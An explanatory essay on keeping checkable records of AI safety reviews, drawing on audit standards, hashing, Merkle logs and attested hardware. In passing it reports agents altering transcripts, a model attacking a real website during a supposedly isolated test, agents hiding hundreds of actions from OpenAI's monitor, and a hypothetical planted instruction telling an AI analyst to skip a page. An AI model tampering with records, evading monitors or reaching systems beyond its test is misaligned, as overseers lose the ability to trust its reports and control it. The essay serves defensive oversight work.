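The public knows that agents altered some transcripts in the Hugging Face incident, and that METR's own analysis contained mistakes, mainly because METR chose to disclose both. A less candid reviewer could have kept quiet. A record of what the reviewer planned, saw, tested, left out, concluded and changed lets others find out what happened without relying on the reviewer to disclose it.

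### The accountants' file

Auditors of US public companies have had to keep a record of their work that others can check since 2004. The main test in the PCAOB's audit documentation standard, *AS 1215*, is whether an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit could understand what the team did, when, how extensively and with what results, and could see who did the work and who reviewed it. "Experienced" means that this auditor understands auditing and has studied the client's industry, so the team doesn't have to write the record for a beginner. The test comes from US government auditing standards, according to the background notes to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3*, the same standard under its old number.

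Several other rules make it harder for an auditor to give a misleadingly neat account of the audit afterwards. The file must include significant evidence that contradicts the auditor's conclusion, and show what the team did about it. A team member who disagrees with the conclusion should put the disagreement in writing. If the team tested a sample, the file must identify the items so that someone else can find them, for example as every 40th invoice starting with number 452. The auditor can't fill a gap in the file with a spoken explanation alone.

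The firm must close the file within 14 days of releasing its report (previously 45 days, according to the SEC) and keep it for seven years. Once the file is closed, nobody may delete anything from it, and anyone who adds to it must give their name, the date and the reason.

PCAOB inspectors read these files. The files don't guarantee good audits, as the deficiency rates show, but without them inspectors would have little to review.

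### What to add for AI

The PCAOB wrote AS 1215 for audits of company accounts, so a reviewer of AI would need to add some entries to the record. The table shows these entries for the invented review of a chatbot safeguard.

| What the record should hold | What it would show in the invented review | Nearest rule in AS 1215 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan and pass marks, dated before testing | Whether the reviewer decided how to count textbook chemistry before seeing any replies | Records of planning |
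| Access asked for and refused | Whether the reviewer ever asked for the design notes | Circumstances that made the work difficult |
| Every test run, including discarded ones | Whether the 500 requests were the first batch or the fifth | Procedures performed; contrary evidence |
| Versions of the system and of the reviewer's AI tools | Whether customers use the same chatbot that the reviewer tested | None specific |
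| Raw results | All 500 requests and replies | Identification of the items inspected |
| Judgement calls | Why eight replies did not count as leaks | Basis for the conclusions |
| Dissent | Whether anyone on the team wanted to count them | Disagreements within the team |
| Edits that the auditee requested | Who proposed the words "limited circumstances" | None specific |
| Later corrections | What changed after publication, and why | Dated and explained additions |

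Discarded runs matter because a reviewer can get almost any result by trying often enough. Suppose a safeguard lets through 3 in 100 single-message requests, which breaks the developer's limit of 2 in 100. The safeguard would still pass a single test of 500 requests by luck about 11% of the time. If a reviewer ran the test five times and reported only the best result, it would pass about 46% of the time. Reviewers can have honest reasons to discard a run, such as a crash, so they should be allowed to do so if they record the reason.

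Versions matter because people sometimes discover a fault in a test setup months later. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of security tests, describes a test that the evaluator Irregular ran for OpenAI. The test environment was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet. An invented target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real website. Anthropic later reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had reached real systems.

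The commentary recommends a dated record for every run, with the version of the test software, its network settings, the list of targets, the configuration of the model and its safeguards, and an identifier for the stored evidence. A client that hears about a faulty setup could then ask whether its own test had used it. Without such a record, the evaluator has to reconstruct the answer from logs that may no longer exist.

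Recording a product's name and version number may not be enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of AI guardrails that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off. They want the record to show which rules were running.

### Repeating a sample of the work

With a good record, a checker can repeat part of the review and see whether the same result comes out, which auditors call re-performance. The checker doesn't have to repeat everything. Suppose an AI tool has marked 100,000 chatbot replies as harmful or harmless. The checker marks 59 of them again, chosen at random, and agrees with the tool every time. If 5% of the tool's marks were wrong, the chance of this happening would be

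0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

Because this chance is less than 5%, the checker can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. (With 58 replies the chance would be 5.1%, just above the limit.) This means that when a set of marks has 5% or more errors, a checker who always follows this procedure will wrongly accept it at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the tool is that accurate.

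The sample size depends mainly on how low an error rate the checker wants to establish, and very little on the total number of replies. If the checker finds no mistakes, a sample of 59 replies puts the upper limit on the error rate at 5%, and a sample of 299 puts it at 1%. One mistake among the 59 raises the limit to almost 8%, and the checker then needs a sample of 93 with no further mistakes to bring it back to 5%. The checker also has to choose the sample after the reviewer has closed the file, because otherwise the reviewer could tidy up only those records.

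An error rate below 5% may not be good enough. In the invented review, 5% of the 500 replies is 25, but six leaks wrongly marked as harmless would change the verdict, because the reviewer counted five leaks and the limit allows only ten. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those six, the checker would have to re-mark about 194 of the 495 replies marked harmless, and at that point it would be simpler to re-mark them all.

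METR (2025) published an error rate for some of its own work. It released a dataset of AI agents' runs, labelled by whether the agent had misbehaved. People checked 2,690 of the labels, and METR used only those runs for its results on monitoring. It estimated that 6% of the other 8,229 labels, or about 490, were wrong. If that estimate is right, someone who checked 59 of those labels would have found at least one error about 97% of the time.

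Re-marking saved replies is usually more informative than sending the requests again. If two people disagree about a saved reply, a third can look at it. New replies will differ by chance, so a second batch of 500 could easily contain eight leaks instead of five even if nobody made a mistake. The vendor may also have withdrawn the model. Measuring drift requires saved replies too, because the reviewer has to re-score old cases.

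Re-performance can take a very long time when records are long. Some transcripts in the Hugging Face incident would have taken 100 hours to read, and repeating 59 readings of that length would take one person about three years. A checker facing that much work would have to test smaller claims, such as whether a quoted passage shows what the reviewer reported.

Re-performance can't reveal that the reviewer left out a test. A checker could re-mark all 500 single-message replies in the invented review and agree with every mark, even though the safeguard fails on requests split across several messages. The plan and the list of access the reviewer was refused might hint at the gap, but only to a reader who thinks of split requests.

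The checker also can't sample a run that the reviewer left out of the record, but such runs may be detectable by comparing the record with the developer's count of requests. If the record lists 500 requests and the developer's servers received 2,500 from the reviewer's account, the reviewer needs to explain the other 2,000.

### Committing to a plan without revealing it

A plan written in advance is useful only if the reviewer can later prove that nobody has changed it. Publishing the plan would prove this but would also reveal the tests to the developer. The reviewer can instead publish a hash of the plan, which is a short string of characters computed from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. It isn't feasible to recover the file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash.

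The procedure has five steps:

1. The reviewer writes the plan, including the pass marks, and adds a long random number at the end.
2. The reviewer computes the hash of this file and sends it to several outsiders, who note the date.
3. The reviewer runs the tests.
4. Afterwards, the reviewer releases the plan and the random number, either to everyone or only to a checker.
5. The checker computes the hash again and compares it with the one that the outsiders hold.

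Without the random number, a developer who thought there were only ten likely plans could hash all ten and see which one matched.

Hashing a bad plan doesn't improve it, and a dishonest reviewer could still commit to five plans and reveal only the one that suited the results. To prevent this selective disclosure, somebody has to keep a public list of commitments, and the reviewer has to reveal the plan behind every one.

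### Making later changes visible

Hashes can also protect the record as it grows. Suppose a reviewer has four test results, A, B, C and D. The reviewer hashes each one, then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the pair, and does the same for C and D. Hashing the two new hashes together gives a single string, the root, which depends on all four test results. If anyone changes one digit in B, the root changes. This structure is a Merkle tree.

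To prove that B is part of the record, the reviewer gives the checker B, the hash of A and the hash of the C–D pair. The checker can then recompute the root without seeing A, C or D. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so 500 records need nine hashes and a million need 20. A checker can therefore confirm that one test result belongs to a confidential file without seeing the rest of the file.

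The root is useful only if the reviewer can't replace it unnoticed. The reviewer sends each new root to outside witnesses, who sign it and keep a copy. As the record grows, the reviewer supplies a short proof that the new tree still contains all the old records unchanged. The witnesses can compare their copies to find out whether the reviewer has shown different versions to different people. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses trees and proofs of this kind, and Ghanem and Al-Bander take it as their model.

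Witnesses can protect only what they have already received. If a reviewer sends them a root every Friday, nobody can tell whether the reviewer changed Monday's result on Wednesday. And if the reviewer records a false result and commits to it at once, the log will preserve it unchanged.

### Showing which code produced a result

Some computer chips can provide evidence about where a result came from. They have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the owner of the computer can't look into or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to run a test when the developer doesn't want to reveal its model and the auditor doesn't want to reveal its questions. It works like this:

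1. The sealed area starts up with software that both sides have inspected, and creates a fresh encryption key.
2. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that gives a measurement of the loaded software and the new key. It signs with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip.
3. The developer checks the attestation and sends in the model, encrypted. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
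4. The sealed area runs the test and produces a score.
5. The chip signs a second statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

A user can later ask for evidence that a particular reply came from the model with that score. The method also catches honest mistakes, such as mixing up two sets of results or releasing the wrong version of a model.

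Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran three standard tests of 500 questions each on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. They had to compress the model to make it fit, and on one test it got 51.4% of questions right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. An attested result for a compressed model is therefore not quite evidence about the full model, though their protocol can prove that one is a compressed copy of the other.

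The prototype was about 100 times slower than an ordinary graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues report that it cost 21.7 times as much to run, but their prices per 100,000 tokens, $5.80 for the prototype and $0.12 for the graphics processor, imply about 48 times. The lower figure seems to compare the graphics processor with an ordinary processor running without the sealed area. At those rates, producing 500 chatbot replies of 300 tokens each would take about 23 hours instead of 12 minutes, and cost about $9 instead of 18 cents.

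That is affordable for a small test, and Schnabl and colleagues expect newer hardware to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times. It is harder to see how the method would work for the most important reviews. The largest models need many processors at once, which the sealed hardware they considered didn't support, and an investigation like METR's can't follow a fixed program from start to finish.

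Everybody also has to trust the maker of the chip, and researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. Running the same test on chips from different makers would give users a choice of whom to trust, but a single compromised chip could then leak the model or the questions. An attestation also shows only which code ran. If the code sends single-message requests, the result will be authentic but won't answer the question the review was meant to answer.

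### Four grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander combine these techniques into the evidence scale of their independence system, which has four grades.

| Grade | What the evidence is | Who could still tamper with it unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The AI agent's own account | The agent itself, and anyone who controls it |
| 1 | Ordinary logs that the provider controls | The operator, the host or the provider |
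| 2 | Signed records in a log with outside witnesses | A provider that invents records before they enter the log |
| 3 | Records from attested hardware, or with a mathematical proof of what the model computed | Someone who has broken the hardware or the system that vouches for it |

The evidence for a whole audit gets the grade of the weakest record that the audit's conclusion depends on. If the conclusion depends on nine attested test results and one ordinary log, the grade is 1. The scale also applies to AI reviewers. If an analysis agent reports that it has read 300 transcripts and found nothing, its report is only grade 0 evidence that it read them.

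Most reviewers could probably stop at grade 2 for now. None of the four kinds of fault in Ghanem and Al-Bander's original model requires grade 3 evidence to detect. But when they added a provider that invents records before committing them, every audit with evidence of grade 2 or lower failed to detect it. Grade 3 is therefore worth using mainly where the company under review might deliberately fake its records. Ghanem and Al-Bander also caution that mathematical proofs aren't yet practical for the most advanced models.

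### Intact records that describe only part of a file

A record can get the highest grade and still mislead people, because the grades don't measure how much the record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander take an example from Certisyn, a verification tool provider that kept hashes of the contents of 3,413 public web addresses to detect changes. Certisyn had to exclude 82 addresses because its tool might have read only part of the file. For 74 of them, the tool had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read.

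The hashes of those files were correct, but they covered only the first part of each file, so a change further on would not have affected them. Certisyn could have signed the hashes, had them witnessed and produced them on attested hardware without fixing this. Checking only each file's length would have been worse, because 294 of the 298 pages whose contents changed stayed exactly the same length.

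Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require every important record to declare its coverage. It must state whether the observation finished, what set of things it was drawn from, and what the reviewer excluded and why. A record without this statement can support conclusions only about the part that somebody observed. They keep this separate from the four grades because a record's completeness doesn't determine how easily it can be faked. An audit report should give the share of its important records that declare their coverage.

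The example comes from a company grading its own work, and only 2.4% of the addresses were affected. The affected share can be far larger. The first 285 transcripts METR received from OpenAI covered only about 30% of the agents' activity, and no signature or hash would have revealed that the rest was missing.

The rule works best when the reviewer knows what a complete review would cover. Certisyn knew its tool's limit, and METR could compare the transcripts with a message board, but a reviewer who has never thought of split requests won't list them as an exclusion.

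### Records that the system under review can reach

Traditional auditors worry that a client might alter the books, and a reviewer of AI agents also has to worry that the agents might alter the record. Rein (2026), who works at METR, argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that if people treat an AI system as a possible adversary, they should treat its transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted input, the security term for data that might be false or might compromise the program that reads it. For instance, a transcript could contain an instruction for an AI analyst to skip the next page. Rein concludes that the systems that record and display transcripts need the same protection as other security-critical systems.

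Rein thinks that current AI systems are fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. In one OpenAI case that Rein links to, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later. But agents altered some records in the Hugging Face incident, and it would be unwise to wait until they are good at hiding misbehaviour before protecting the records. The simplest protection is to copy every record, as it is made, to a system that the agent can't write to. Hashes and witnesses would then show whether anyone had changed the copy.

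Attackers would want the information about weaknesses that a thorough record contains, so the reviewer's own systems are also a target. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on itself. In March, somebody stole a key to its account for public AI models and used up a lot of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes it lost no sensitive information in either case. A small evaluator that keeps detailed records for seven years will need good security throughout that time.

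### What a detailed record costs

Companies worry most about trade secrets. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system in summer 2026 and found, among other flaws, a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from it. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose the redacted material.

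A record can be useful without being public. Financial auditors don't publish their working papers, but inspectors can read them. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards, executives and in some cases regulators, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. The reviewer could also publish a hash of the full report, which would reveal nothing about its contents. A regulator or court that later obtained the report could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it.

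Staff may also write less frankly if they expect other people to read their notes. A tester who thinks the lead reviewer is wrong might say so over lunch instead of in a file that a client's lawyers could demand. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is among AI reviewers. It would most damage the entries on dissent and judgement calls, which depend on people writing down their doubts. Limiting who can read those entries would help, but fewer people could then check them.

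The problem is more serious for people the reviewer interviews. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, other employees may not want their names in anyone's file. A reviewer could keep the names in a separate file that only an oversight body may open. Anyone checking the record would then have to trust that the interviews happened, unless the oversight body confirmed it.

Permanent records can conflict with privacy because AI agents' logs often contain personal data. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend protecting only the records that a conclusion depends on, rather than everything an agent does. A reviewer could also put only hashes in the permanent log and store the personal data separately, where it can still be deleted.

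A long list of required entries also encourages box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Accountants have had the same problem, and under the PCAOB's standard, a checklist with initials next to each step isn't enough on its own to prove that somebody did the work. Many auditors in Gujarat presumably filed complete forms with readings they had never taken. Hashing those forms would have made later changes detectable, but it wouldn't have made the readings accurate.

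A checker should therefore spend more time repeating the reviewers' work than confirming that the record has every section. If reviewers know that somebody will re-mark 59 of their records but not which ones, they have to do all the work reasonably well, because filling in forms won't satisfy the checker.

### Who checks the checker?

Adding a checker seems only to move the problem, since the checker could also be biased, careless or wrong. Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors" would presumably need its own auditor, and so on.

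The usual reply is that a checker of records needs less trust than the reviewer. A reviewer looking for a fault has to think of it, get access to the system and choose a good test, while a checker only has to follow instructions to confirm that a hash matches or that five of 500 replies were marked as leaks. If a checker reports a mismatch, anyone with the same files can repeat the calculation, so a false report won't last long.

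One honest checker is also enough to expose a changed record. Suppose five outsiders hold the original root, and each has an independent 30% chance of comparing it with the current one. At least one of them will notice the change 83% of the time. Adding checkers helps more than adding reviewers who all find the same fault hard to see, because the comparison is equally easy for every checker.

A record does less to reduce the need for trust when only a few people may read it. If a company allows a single checker to see the full record, the public has to trust that checker almost as much as it trusted the reviewer. Choosing the checker at random, or adding a second checker whom the company didn't choose, would reduce the trust required.

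A record helps even less with checking questions of judgement. Checking whether eight textbook answers should count as leaks takes as much skill as deciding it did, and a checker with a similar background may make the same mistake. It is even harder to check whether the plan covered the right tests, because the record may contain nothing about the test that would have found the fault. Comparing hashes doesn't help with that, so somebody has to examine the system itself again, preferably with a different method.
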